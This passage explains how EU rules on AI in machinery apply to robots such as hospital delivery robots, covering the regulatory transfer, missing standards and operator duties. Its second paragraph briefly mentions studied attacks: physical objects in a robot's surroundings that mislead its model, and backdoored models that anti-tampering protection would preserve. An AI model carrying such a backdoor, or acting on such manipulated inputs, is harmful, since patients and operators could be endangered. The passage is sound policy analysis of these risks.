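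A regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. EUROGIP explains that these requirements cover AI with a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. A navigation model that only chooses the route might fall outside them if a separate scanner prevents collisions, even though the model could still send the robot into the wrong room.

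Protection against tampering also does not stop several of the attacks that researchers have studied. Some rely on objects in the robot's surroundings, such as a yoga ball, a sign or a recoloured sofa, which change nothing inside the robot. If the manufacturer unknowingly installs a model that already has a backdoor, protecting that model from later changes also preserves the backdoor.

Technical standards don't yet fill these gaps. EUROGIP reports that there are no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, although the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply. Machine safety standards have traditionally focused on preventing injury and usually treat a stop as the safe outcome. A robot that stops could meet such a standard and still leave a patient without medicine, unless the hospital separately requires a monitor and a fallback.

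Operators who change the model may take on the manufacturer's duties. According to Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*, this happens when a modification to a machine that its manufacturer didn't foresee creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The person who made the modification must then carry out a full safety assessment and attach a new CE marking. A hospital that installs a downloaded navigation model could have these duties.
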